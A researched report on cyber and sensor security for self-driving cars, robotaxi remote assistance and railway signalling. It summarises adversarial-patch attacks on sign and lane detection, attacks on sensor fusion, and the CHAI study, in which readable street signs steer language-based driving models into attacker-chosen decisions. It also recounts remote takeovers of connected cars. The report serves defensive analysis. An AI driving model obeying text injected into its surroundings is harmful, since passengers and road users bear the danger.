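Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the failures is that many cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present and dropped it only after passing the spot. Ordinary tracking software keeps an object in memory for about three seconds at most.

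Suppose that a car gets *m* separate looks at a sign as it approaches, and that an attack works on each look with probability *x*. If one correct look is enough for the car to remember the sign, someone trying to hide it has to succeed every time, whereas someone showing the car a fake sign has to succeed only once:

chance of hiding = *x*ᵐ

chance of faking = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ

As an illustration with invented numbers, an attack that hides a sign on 90% of looks has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of hiding it on every one of 10 independent looks. A fake sign that fools the car on only 10% of looks has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, of fooling it at least once in 10. The hiding attack is nine times as likely to succeed on a single look but about half as likely to succeed over 10.

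The team's full formula lets the probability vary with distance. It divides the approach into stretches and works out the number of looks as

*m* = *d* ÷ (*v·t*)

where *d* is the distance at which the software normally detects the sign, *v* the car's speed and *t* the time it needs to register a sign. RP2 shows why this matters. With full access to the model, it fooled the software in practically every picture taken from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of those taken between 5 and 10 metres. The average over all distances is 56.8%, which sounds effective. Since a car that remembers signs needs just one good look, the formula brings the figure down to 6.6%. FTE falls from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB, the most even of the three, from 87.1% to 45.1%.

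For fake-sign attacks, the correction raises success rates instead of lowering them. The paper that introduced SIB also included a fake-sign attack, which by the formula succeeds 87.6% of the time with full access to the model and 64.2% of the time against unfamiliar models. The corresponding hiding attack succeeds 45.1% and 12.4% of the time.

The formula's assumptions favour the car. Successive looks are not independent, because the light and the printed pattern stay the same, so an attack that works once is more likely to work again. In the road tests, the attack on each combination of car and sign worked either in all three runs or in none, which suggests that the result depended on the combination and little on chance. At 5 miles an hour a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, against less than 4 seconds at 30. If memory protects cars as the team describes,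 their slow test gave the cars more chances to detect the sign than they would get on a road.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation. The one car that did not remember signs withstood all six attacks on it, and the car on which two attacks succeeded did remember stop signs. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential factor and say that, without access to the manufacturers' software, they can only speculate about why one function was so much weaker than the rest.

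### From a wrong label to a wrong move

Some researchers do test how an attack affects the vehicle's behaviour. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for papers in which an attack on a trained model made a whole vehicle fail. They started with 9,748 search results up to January 2024 and ended with 21 papers, 18 on cars and three on drones. Most of the tests took place in simulators.

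When an attack makes the steering model fail, the car leaves its lane or the road. When the object detector misses a real object, the car may hit it, and when it reports one that isn't there, the car may brake hard or stop. When software misreads a traffic light, the car may drive through a junction. In one of the 21 papers, Sato and colleagues (2021) put patches that looked like dirt on the road, and a lane-centring system steered out of its lane. Nguyen and colleagues add that this happened faster than a driver could react, so a human at the wheel would have been a weak safeguard against that attack.

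The taxonomy shows that such chains of events exist, but not how common they are, because it excludes papers that reported no vehicle failure. According to the taxonomy, hardly anyone has studied why some attacks affect a model without making the vehicle fail, which is what a defender would most like to know. In all but four of the papers, the attackers had inside knowledge of the model.

Experiments on physical vehicles are rarer. Nguyen and colleagues used small robot cars that followed a track at walking pace, using a single camera and a trained model. Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight of interference, with ten runs for each type of attack. For most types, they assumed that the attacker already had access to the car's software. The figures below come from the stronger of their two platforms.

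| Interference | Average steering deviation | Change in pictures processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – |
| Steering commands replaced after the model | 0.72 | almost none |
| Adversarial examples, refined in repeated steps | 0.42 | −68.5% |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.27 | +4% |
| Camera pictures dropped | 0.08 | −74.8% |

The team concludes that each type of attack produces its own pattern of effects, which a monitoring program could learn to recognise. That seems plausible for the replaced commands, which pull the steering to one side while the computer runs normally. The pattern for the adversarial examples is less convincing. Processing slowed so much because the team computed the attack on the car's own small computer, so the slowdown reflects their set-up as much as the attack. The figure for replaced commands also varied widely between runs, with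 an average of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.71.

These figures do not measure crashes or lane departures. The team did not record the cars' true paths, and they warn that the results may not apply to larger vehicles that combine several sensors.

### Fusion as protection and as target

Robotaxis do combine several sensors, and researchers disagree about what sensor fusion does for security.

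Sensor fusion makes attacks harder because the software can compare its sources and detect contradictions. For example, a lane line projected onto the road is missing from the stored map, and a printed picture of a pedestrian looks flat to a laser scanner. To avoid detection, an attacker has to fool several sensors about the same object at the same time.

Many researchers accept this argument without testing it. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle sensing, published between 2019 and 2025, and found 16 that propose defences aimed at fusion. They criticise these proposals for offering no evidence that the fusion software would catch the attack. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues provide better, though indirect, support in their taxonomy, where they report that almost every successful attack on a system with fusion needed white-box knowledge of the model. That requirement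 is a real obstacle for a stranger on the street, but much less of one for an insider or anyone with a leaked copy of the model.

The case against relying on fusion starts from the tradeoff every fusion rule makes between missing real objects and reporting false ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker can deceive the camera and the laser scanner independently, each with probability 0.3. If the software accepts a detection from either sensor, the attacker must deceive both to hide an object, which has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, but only one to fake an object, which has probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. If the software requires both sensors to agree, the two probabilities swap, so neither rule makes both attacks hard.

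Several studies support this argument. Cao and colleagues (2021) made a misshapen traffic cone that neither the camera software nor the laser software detected, and the car under test drove into it. Khan and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2024), who reported objects that mislead camera, laser scanner and radar together, and Cheng and colleagues (2024), who disturbed a fusion model by altering only the camera input. The Cheng result is the most worrying for defenders because it suggests that a system combining several sensors can be as vulnerable as its weakest one. However, Khan and colleagues list only dataset tests for this attack, and the attackers had full access to the model.

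Of the 48 attack studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 41 target the input to the sensors, seven the processing and six the fusion stage, with some counted more than once. Only 15 include real-world tests. Attacks on cameras work without inside knowledge more often than attacks on other sensors, while studies of laser and radar mostly assume such knowledge.

Khan and colleagues then simulated their own fusion attack. They took a recorded street scene, pasted a picture of a pedestrian into the camera image, and added matching points to the laser scan. The fusion model reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave to a real car farther off. Their claim that this proves current redundancy checks are insufficient goes further than the test supports. They had given the model consistent evidence of a pedestrian from both sensors, so it was right to report one.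 The difficult part is producing such evidence in front of a moving car, and they acknowledge that they did not show this. They list reasons why it might fail, including distance, sunlight and the filters built into car cameras.

On present evidence, sensor fusion makes attacks harder but not impossible. How much harder is unknown for robotaxis, the cars that matter most, because their fusion software is largely closed to academic researchers. Testing coordinated attacks on several sensors also requires expensive equipment and a closed track. Solanki, Al Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Navigational Perception Sensors’ Security in Autonomous Vehicles*, also identify such attacks as a research gap.

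### Driving models that take language

Some newer driving systems contain a model that processes both images and language, so it can describe a scene in words, reason about it and choose an action. One example is Alpamayo R1, which writes out its reasons while producing a planned path ten times a second, according to *Lost in Fog* (2026). Developers hope these models will handle rare situations better, but a model that understands language can also mistake text in the street for an instruction.

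In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that use signs people can read. They assumed an attacker who cannot touch the vehicle or see inside the model, but who can query the model beforehand and knows its task. Against DriveLM, a research system for driving, the signs produced the decision the attacker wanted in 81.8% of attempts. The rate was 95.5% against a drone system that tracks objects and 72.8% against one that chooses emergency landing sites. The signs succeeded in at least 87% of attempts on a small real robotic vehicle. They also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English.

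Holding up a sign was often not enough to mislead the model. When a person held up the words "Go Onward" while pedestrians were crossing, DriveLM correctly decided to stop. It also ignored a sign that said "Proceed", but decided to drive on when the researchers changed the sign's look and kept the word. The model evidently weighed the sign against the rest of the scene, and small differences changed its decision. This makes the weakness hard to find by trying a few obvious signs.

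These percentages mostly count decisions that a model stated in words. In a car on sale, other software might block such a decision before it reaches the brakes, for example a separate collision check that doesn't use language. The experiment on the robotic vehicle was closer to real driving, but driving a small vehicle in a test area is still very different from driving a robotaxi in traffic. Passers-by can also notice and report a written sign, unlike a pattern that only a computer misreads.

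A self-driving system's good results in bad weather or with poor picture quality are weak evidence that it can withstand attacks on its sensors or software. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, scores planned paths out of 100. Its best model scored 91.27 on clean pictures and 90.78 on average across five kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. Training on deliberately degraded pictures had reduced the drop from 0.98 points to 0.48. But this kind of corruption damages pictures at random, while an attacker looks for the particular change that leads to a wrong decision, so a model that handles corruption very well can still be vulnerable to attack. Averages also hide individual failures. In two scenes with blurred pictures, a competing model with a nearly equal score planned a path that ended in a collision.

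Researchers have begun to test what such errors do over a whole drive. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) places printed patterns in a driving simulator. In one scenario the patterns are meant to make the models overlook a pedestrian on a crossing, and in the other to make them steer off course on a motorway. All the models use only cameras, so the results cannot show whether a laser scanner would have protected the pedestrian. *ICR-Drive* (2026), also in a simulator, changes the instructions that a driving model receives. A misread instruction can cause a missed turn or a traffic violation some time later, which a test with single questions and answers would not reveal.

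### Checks, redundancy and monitoring

Defences against all these attacks have to catch false information before the car acts on it. A consistency check compares two sources of information to see whether both can be true. It can compare the camera with the laser scanner, the current picture with the last few, or a sign with the stored map.

Checking signs against a second source of information should help more against fake signs than against attempts to hide real ones. Because the software remembers signs it has read, a defence against hiding has to restore a correct reading only once during the approach, while a defence against a fake has to reject it at every look. Yet of the 13 leading brands in the United States that offer sign reading, Wang and colleagues found 12 whose websites and manuals mention only the camera. A map would be the natural second source, since it could show that a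 stop sign in the middle of a motorway is suspicious. But maps go out of date, and software that ignored every sign missing from its map would also ignore the temporary signs at roadworks.

Redundant sensors protect better when they are of different kinds than when they are copies of one. As the example with the two probabilities of 0.3 shows, the benefit depends on the fusion rule and on whether the maker has tested that rule against both hidden and fake objects. Khan and colleagues found that most defences in the literature address only one specific attack, and that some papers propose no defence.

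A monitor checks the driving system for signs of trouble while it runs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting how fast the steering may change, checking that camera pictures are fresh, and tracking processing time. They tested none of these, and they leave open whether an attacker who knew about the monitor could avoid setting it off. Khan and colleagues found no study of attacks that degrade a sensor slowly over weeks or months, and a monitor that looks for sudden changes could easily miss such an attack.

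Deciding what the car should do after an alarm is harder. The usual response is a safe stop, so an overly sensitive monitor would cause needless stops. Suppose that a monitor makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. At 36,000 checks an hour, that is one false alarm about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 4,488 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make roughly 1,600 needless stops daily. Requiring the alarm to last for half a second before the car reacts would prevent many of them, but at 30 miles an hour the car would travel another 6.7 metres in that time.

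## Securing the car's networks, its updates and the services behind the fleet

An attacker who can send commands directly to a car's brakes does not need to fool its cameras. The American security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed this in July 2015 by remotely taking over a Jeep Cherokee during a test drive for *Wired* magazine. They got in through the touchscreen system, cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch beside the highway. In Scientific American's *Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, Miller called the remote access the big difference from the pair's earlier work. Other researchers had published remote takeovers of car functions in 2011, so carmakers had some warning.

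CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a public warning about the flaw, describes the limits of the takeover. The researchers could stop the engine, slam on the brakes or disable them only at lower speeds, and could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. They could also track the car's position and speed.

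The maker, Fiat Chrysler, responded within three days of the *Wired* story. On 23 July it had a block in the mobile network that kept outsiders from reaching the affected systems, and owners did not need to do anything. The next day it announced a recall of roughly 1.4 million vehicles, PBS reported. The recall included a software update that closed the opening, but owners had to install it themselves or drive to a dealer. The company said it knew of no criminal hack of any of its vehicles.

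The CERT Coordination Center scored the flaw 8.5 out of 10 on CVSS, then lowered the score to 6.7, partly because an official fix existed. That adjustment is the same whether the maker has only published the fix or 1.4 million owners have installed it.

As the CERT Coordination Center describes them, neither the block nor the update separated the touchscreen from the brakes. The center called software updates "a necessary but insufficient defensive activity" and advised carmakers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and remote communications, and to plan for skilled, well-funded attackers.

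Since 2015 many carmakers have adopted over-the-air updates. Cars have also gained more connections, and researchers have kept finding ways to break into them, including through infotainment systems at hacking contests. In a 2020 letter, Senator Markey's office listed remote hacks of Teslas from 2016 onwards and of a BMW in 2018, and complained that the federal regulator had not publicly responded to them.

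### Networks that accept any sender

The Jeep's brakes responded because of the design of the CAN bus, which the German supplier Bosch developed in the 1980s. The bus lets a car's control units share one pair of wires instead of using a separate wire for every connection. Each message starts with a label for its content, such as wheel speed, and contains no sender's address. Every unit receives every message and uses the labels to pick out the ones it acts on. This design is cheap, and engineers can add a unit without changing the others.

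Each message also carries a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message. If electrical noise damages the message, the checksum no longer matches and the receiving units discard the message. But any unit can calculate a correct checksum for a false message, so the checksum does not protect against intruders. Intruders were not a pressing concern for Bosch's engineers, because an intruder would have had to open up the car to reach the wires.

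That assumption failed once makers built units that connected to both the car's internal network and the mobile network. It also explains why the CAN bus scores so high in the academic threat rankings.

### Five defences inside the car

Separating the car's networks is the most obvious defence against an attack like the one on the Jeep. The maker puts the touchscreen and radio link on one network and the brakes and steering on another, and a gateway between them passes only the types of message on a fixed list. An intruder who takes over the touchscreen can then send the brakes and steering only those types of message.

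Some messages still have to cross the gateway, such as updates for the brake unit and requests to unlock the doors, both of which arrive by radio. A robotaxi's networks are harder to separate than a private car's because its driving computer receives addresses and advice from the company and also sends commands to the brakes. The gateway can restrict what reaches that computer, but it can't cut the computer off from either the company or the brakes.

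Authenticating messages deals with the missing sender. The sending and receiving units share a secret key, and the sender attaches a short tag to each message:

tag = *F*(key, message, counter)

The receiver does the same calculation and ignores the message if the tags differ. The counter goes up with every message, so an intruder cannot record a genuine one and replay it later. A standard CAN message holds at most 64 bits of data, so a 24-bit tag and an 8-bit counter leave only half of that for the content. An intruder without the key has one chance in 2²⁴, about 17 million, of guessing a 24-bit tag. At 100 guesses a second, a correct guess would take 47 hours on average, and the receiver would have rejected millions of messages by then. Newer versions of the bus have room for longer tags.

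Tags don't help if the intruder controls a unit that holds the key, because the unit's false messages then have valid tags. They don't help against the attacks on sensors either. If a driving computer brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, the command has a valid tag, since the computer did send it. The maker also has to give each car its own keys and manage them for years, including whenever a workshop replaces a part.

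Verified start-up checks the software on a control unit before it runs. A small, unalterable program in the chip checks a digital signature on the next piece of software, which then checks the one after it. Signing requires a private key, and any unit with the matching public key can verify the signature. If a check fails, the unit does not start or loads a safe copy.

The check establishes where software came from and that nobody has changed it, but not that it is free of flaws. The opening in the Jeep would have passed because Fiat Chrysler shipped it as part of the configuration. Verified start-up can also miss changes that an intruder makes in memory while the car is running. The electromagnetic-pulse attack that Breier and Hou rated targets this check, though it requires physical access to the unit.

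Signed updates apply the same mathematics to new software, which the car accepts only with the maker's signature. The car should also refuse a genuine update older than its current software, because installing it would restore flaws that the maker has fixed. Anyone who obtains the signing key, or gets into the system that does the signing, can send software that every car will accept, so a careful maker keeps the key off the internet and requires more than one person to approve its use.

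A signature doesn't reveal mistakes either, but a company can catch some by sending an update to a few cars first. Suppose a faulty update makes one car in 50 fail on its first day. If the company starts with 45 cars, about 1% of a fleet the size of Waymo's, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98⁴⁵, or about 0.6. With 224 cars, or 5%, it is 0.99. Sending updates in stages works well for accidental faults but much less well against a malicious update, whose author can have it do nothing until the whole fleet has it. It also delays urgent security fixes, so a company has to decide in advance which updates may skip the stages.

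Intrusion detection monitors the traffic on the car's networks for anything unusual, such as a message that arrives twice as often as it should. Its weakness is that real attacks are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If the system raised one false alarm per car per year in a fleet of 4,488 cars, and one real attack hit the fleet each year, staff would receive about 12 alarms a day. Only one alarm in 4,489 would be real, and few staff would still be checking closely after a month.

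A fleet operator can judge alarms better than a private owner by comparing cars. If the fleet produces 12 false alarms a day, the operator expects one every two hours on average, so the same alarm in 20 cars within an hour deserves immediate attention. Comparing cars would not help the operator tell an attack on a single car from a false alarm.

### Commands from the maker's own servers

None of these defences helps if a false command comes from the maker's genuine server, because the car receives an authenticated request through the proper channel and carries it out.

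*Hacking Kia* describes flaws that the security researcher Sam Curry and his colleagues found in the carmaker's web services in June 2024. Using only a licence plate number, they could take over a Kia's remote functions in about 30 seconds, whether or not its owner subscribed to Kia's connected services. On most recent models they could locate the car, lock and unlock it, start and stop it, and sound the horn, and on some they could also use its cameras. They could obtain the owner's name, phone number and addresses, and add themselves as a second user without the owner noticing.

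The researchers reported the flaws on 11 June. Kia replied three days later that it was investigating. Curry's timeline shows no further reply until 14 August, 64 days after the report, when the company wrote that it had fixed the flaws and was testing the fix. The researchers checked the fix before publishing on 26 September. They never released their demonstration tool, and Kia found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws maliciously.

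In November 2024 Curry and Shubham Shah found a similar problem at Subaru, which Curry made public in *Hacking Subaru* in January 2025. They got into a system meant for employees, from which they could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate practically any internet-connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could also retrieve where a car had been over the past year, accurate to within five metres. They retrieved about 1,600 positions for Curry's mother's car and, with a friend's permission, unlocked her car. The friend received no notification. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after their report.

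Both companies fixed the flaws on their own servers, so owners, unlike those in the Jeep case, had nothing to install. How long customers stayed exposed therefore depended on how fast each company acted and perhaps on how complicated its flaws were. The researchers did not gain control of steering or brakes in either case. But they could reach millions of cars, whereas the Jeep demonstration involved one, and the ability to unlock cars and follow their owners would be useful to thieves and stalkers.

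Subaru's fix kept outsiders out of the employee system, but employees could still use it. Curry says a junior employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car owner in California without raising any alarm, because such lookups are part of the job. An insider could therefore misuse the system without exploiting a flaw. Makers can reduce this risk by having the server check each request as well as each login. For example, the server could let a support worker open only the record of a customer who has just called. It could also notify owners whenever someone adds a user to their car.

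A robotaxi company depends on its servers far more than Kia or Subaru does, because those servers relay the cars' destinations and the advice from remote staff.

### Staff who advise the cars

In February 2026, Senator Markey sent letters to seven companies with 14 questions about remote assistance, including staffing, delays and cybersecurity. His office published the results and the companies' replies in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Several companies would not say how often staff intervene, citing trade secrets, and the trucking company Aurora (2026) wrote only that the frequency "varies".

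How often cars request help matters for security because it shows how much a fleet depends on its link to the staff. A car could do without the link for a day if it requested help once a month, but not if it did so several times an hour. The letters give only hints of this rate. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests by themselves before anyone answers. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but this change in the mix doesn't show whether the number of requests fell.

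The companies were more open about where their staff sit and what they can do. The delays below are one-way signal delays between vehicle and staff.

| Company | Where the staff work | Can they move the vehicle? | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to the staff, 80 back |
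| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 miles an hour | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Only off a fast road, at 2 miles an hour | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 |

Tesla is the only one of the seven whose staff may take direct control of a car. Tesla describes this in its letter as a last resort. Staff can take control only when the car is stationary or almost stationary and its driving system grants them control. They can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, restart its systems and change its destination.

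Waymo has something similar, but only for a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee in the United States can prompt the car to roll forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. By February 2026 nobody had used this outside training.

An intruder with a staff account can use any function that staff can. Aurora's approach is therefore the strongest in principle, because its trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration. That protection depends on the security of Aurora's updates, since new software could add such a function. Tesla's speed limit also reduces the damage an intruder could do, provided that the car itself enforces it. A car at 10 miles an hour has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30, though it can still injure someone.

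On protecting the link itself, the letters vary a good deal in detail:

- Waymo and Tesla require staff to log in with a hardware device as well as a password or similar. Waymo's staff work only on computers that the company manages, and each account can use only the functions for which its holder has passed a test.
- Tesla's staff cannot connect to a car whenever they like, because software assigns them to cars that have asked for help. Subaru's employee system had no such restriction.
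- Zoox's cars communicate over a private wireless network, and its staff have no access to riders' personal information.
- Motional's staff see the outside of the car but not the cabin.
- May Mobility has an operations centre that monitors the traffic between vehicles and servers for threats, and its system rejects commands that have expired.
- Nuro wrote that publishing the details could create security weaknesses. Aurora offered a private briefing.

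These are the companies' own descriptions, and few come with outside evidence. Waymo cites a 2025 audit by the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD, which spent several days at one of Waymo's assistance centres and also looked at cybersecurity. Tesla cites certification to ISO/SAE 21434, which shows that it has a process for managing risks but not how well the remote link would resist an attack.

The main defence in all seven letters is the vehicle's ability to refuse bad advice. Waymo wrote that its driving system decides whether to use a suggestion and is designed to refuse paths that are unsafe in current conditions. In one of its examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

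There is evidence against relying too much on a car's ability to reject bad advice from remote staff. The federal National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote employee had given it incorrect information. The Office of Senator Markey concludes that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances. A car can reliably reject advice that its sensors contradict, such as a path through a cyclist. But it asks for help mostly when it can't interpret a scene with confidence, and then it has little evidence to check the answer against. Someone with a stolen remote employee's account would probably have trouble steering a car into a wall, but much less trouble getting it to break a traffic rule that it was unsure about.

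Markey's office is also concerned about delays and about Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who make up half of the roughly 70 people on duty and need a Philippine driving licence instead of an American one. The office cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for advice. The 100-millisecond difference between Waymo's two delays looks minor for advice. A cyclist riding at 5 metres a second covers half a metre in that time, but 25 metres in the five seconds someone might take to study the scene, so the cyclist's safety depends on the car's check at the moment it moves.

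Where the staff work affects the risk from insiders and which laws apply. Waymo's overseas staff work through contractors, and the senator's office notes that foreign rules on cybersecurity and data protection may apply to them instead of American ones. Waymo replies that only staff in the United States handle the most complex cases, and that having four sites on two continents makes the service harder to knock out, because work moves to another site if one fails.

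### When a whole fleet stops

Spreading staff over four sites helps if one site fails, but not if too many cars send requests for help at once. That happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went out.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and sent so many requests that a backlog built up. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The most detailed public account is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator. It reports that 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made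 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car eventually drove on in 96% of cases, and someone had to come and move it in the other 64 or so.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a service can tip over. Suppose that each answer takes a member of staff one minute and that each car drives for five minutes in the blackout before it needs another answer (both figures are invented). If all 70 staff worldwide attended to San Francisco, they would give 70 answers a minute. With 829 cars, each car would get an answer every 829 ÷ 70 = 11.8 minutes. It would spend five of those minutes driving, and so

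time stopped per request = 829 ÷ 70 − 5 ≈ 6.8 minutes

With 420 cars, each would get an answer every six minutes and would stop only for the minute the answer takes. Doubling the number of cars would make the stops almost seven times as long. Waymo's fleet grew by about half between early 2026 and November, so the same blackout would now cause longer stops unless its cars ask less often or its staff has grown.

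The stalled cars also affected emergency services. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew heading to an active fire. A city transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m. because the suspension did not clear cars that were already stuck. SFMTA cautions that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout in its records.

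Waymo attributed the problem to late replies. Its cars are designed to find a place to pull over if they lose their connection, but many were still connected and waited in the road for a reply. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith observed on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them in the right order is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

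Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026. It has since sent the whole fleet an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they hesitate less. The company says it can bring in more staff during major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative could not say how many. A state law gives operators until 1 July 2026 to provide first responders with a phone line that reaches a human within 30 seconds.

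A fleet in China also stalled on 31 March 2026, when numerous robotaxis from the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, some in fast-moving traffic. A traffic officer in a video said at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, 2026), while AP reports more than 100, citing the police statement. The police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating, and reported no injuries. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. After pressing the emergency button and waiting longer, the passenger got out.

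Baidu had still not commented on the cause when Chinese regulators paused new permits for autonomous vehicles about four weeks later, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which shared component failed, or whether another company's fleet has the same weakness. Other operators can learn much more from the San Francisco case, because the city and Waymo have published figures on it.

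There is no public evidence that an attacker caused the stall in either city, but both stalls show what could happen if someone deliberately disabled a service that every car needs. In the invented threat assessment for a remote-assistance link, the team rated the impact of losing the link across a district as major. A 40-minute delay to an ambulance suggests that people could die, which would make the impact severe. With feasibility still high, the risk would rise from 4 to 5, above that of false advice.

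San Francisco's transport agency has asked the state to require emergency plans from every operator, scaled to its fleet size, and to have operators test them in exercises with the city. It also wants to know where Waymo's cars were stopped on 20 December and for how long. Waymo has given those details to the state regulator but claims they are confidential, so the city's planners have not seen them.

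## Securing trains and railway signalling

Long before railways had software, their rule was to stop the train when in doubt. A train cannot swerve, and at speed it needs hundreds of metres to stop, often farther than its driver can see. Signalling engineers therefore design equipment to be fail-safe, meaning that a fault has the same effect as a red signal. In the classic design, a weak electric current runs through the rails of each stretch of track and holds the signal at green. A train on that stretch short-circuits the current and turns the signal red. A broken rail, a cut wire or a dead battery also interrupts the current and turns the signal red. Air brakes are fail-safe too, because pressure in a pipe along the train holds them off and a burst pipe applies them.

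The rule works well against faults, which are mostly rare and scattered, but less well against people who want to disrupt the service, because they only have to create doubt. To make trains collide, an attacker would have to defeat equipment built to prevent collisions, whereas a false alarm disrupts the service by triggering the railway's own safety rules.

The cost of a short stop depends on how busy the line is. Suppose that a metro runs a train every 120 seconds and that its signalling allows one every 90 seconds. After a stop of 20 minutes, each train can make up only 30 seconds on the one in front, so

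trains delayed = 1,200 ÷ (120 − 90) = 40

Those trains take an hour (40 × 90 seconds) to clear the backlog, and their delays add up to about 400 minutes. Late in the evening, with a train every ten minutes, the same stop would delay three trains by a total of about 35 minutes.

Stopping a train can also lead to injuries. On 16 September 2026, a passenger pulled the emergency brake on a commuter train approaching Grand Central Terminal in New York because of a woman whose behaviour made passengers think she had a gun or a bomb. The train stopped 100 yards short of the platform and around 60 people rushed onto the tracks, as Gonella (2026) reported in *Woman at center of Grand Central commuter chaos arraigned on felony charges*. The railway had to switch off the electric third rail and suspend service to the station's lower level, and at least three passengers needed medical treatment. The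 passengers fled mainly because they feared the woman, but at a platform they could have left the train without stepping onto the tracks.

A stopped train can also be hit by another train. On 28 April 2026 a long-distance train ran into a stationary commuter train near Jakarta, killing 16 women in the commuter train's last carriage and injuring 107 other people. The Straits Times' *Indonesia charges train driver over crash that killed 16 women* (2026) reports that signalling and communication failures played a part and that police accuse the long-distance train's driver of braking too late. No attacker was involved. Where the signalling works, a false alarm alone should not cause such a collision, because the track behind a standing train stays closed to the next one, but every unnecessary stop relies on that protection.

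### A false alarm in Taiwan

At 11:23 p.m. on 5 April 2026, during the Qingming holiday, someone sent a false general alarm, a message of the highest priority, to the control centre of Taiwan's high-speed railway. The alarm appeared to come from a maintenance worker's handheld radio. According to the operator's statement, reported in *Student who allegedly disrupted rail network on bail* (Shan, 2026), three trains made emergency stops and normal service resumed at 11:43, after inspections.

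Control-centre staff then contacted the sender, who gave contradictory answers and broke off the conversation. The company checked that it still had all its own radios and went to the police the next day. At the end of April police arrested a 23-year-old university student and radio enthusiast, who was released on bail of NT$100,000. Prosecutors indicted him on 7 October and asked for two years in prison. They believe he acted out of curiosity about radio technology. They also charged a 20-year-old friend with supplying a radio and the railway's settings. A court has yet to test these allegations.

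The operator counted three stopped trains, while Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026) and much of the press counted four. The difference is a train that was running empty, according to the indictment as reported by 張 (2026) in *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統！發緊急訊號釀3列車急煞 檢起訴求刑2年*; the other three were carrying passengers. The same account gives 48 minutes as the four trains' combined delay, an average of 12 minutes each, though many reports describe trains standing still for 48 minutes.

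Reports also disagree about who applied the brakes. SC Media's *Taiwanese student arrested for halting high-speed trains with radio hack* reports that the signal triggered the emergency braking system. heise's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system* reports that the trains automatically received an instruction to make a manual emergency stop. The indictment supports heise's version. A computer at the control centre forwarded the alarm to trains near the sender, and their drivers braked by hand. The drivers had little choice, because the railway's rules treat a general alarm as a possible matter of life and death and require trains in the area to stop at once (Paganini, 2026, *Taiwan High-Speed Rail Emergency Braking Hack*).

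Paganini cites local reports that the railway company had used the same security settings for 19 years, as long as the line has been open. The news site Domino Theory reports the same about the encryption keys. The longer settings stay in use, the more likely it is that someone outside the company has learned them. If, for illustration, the chance of this were 5% each year, the chance that it had happened at least once in 19 years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. If the company changed the settings every year, the chance that an outsider knew the current ones would never exceed 5%, and any settings an outsider had learned would stop working within a year.

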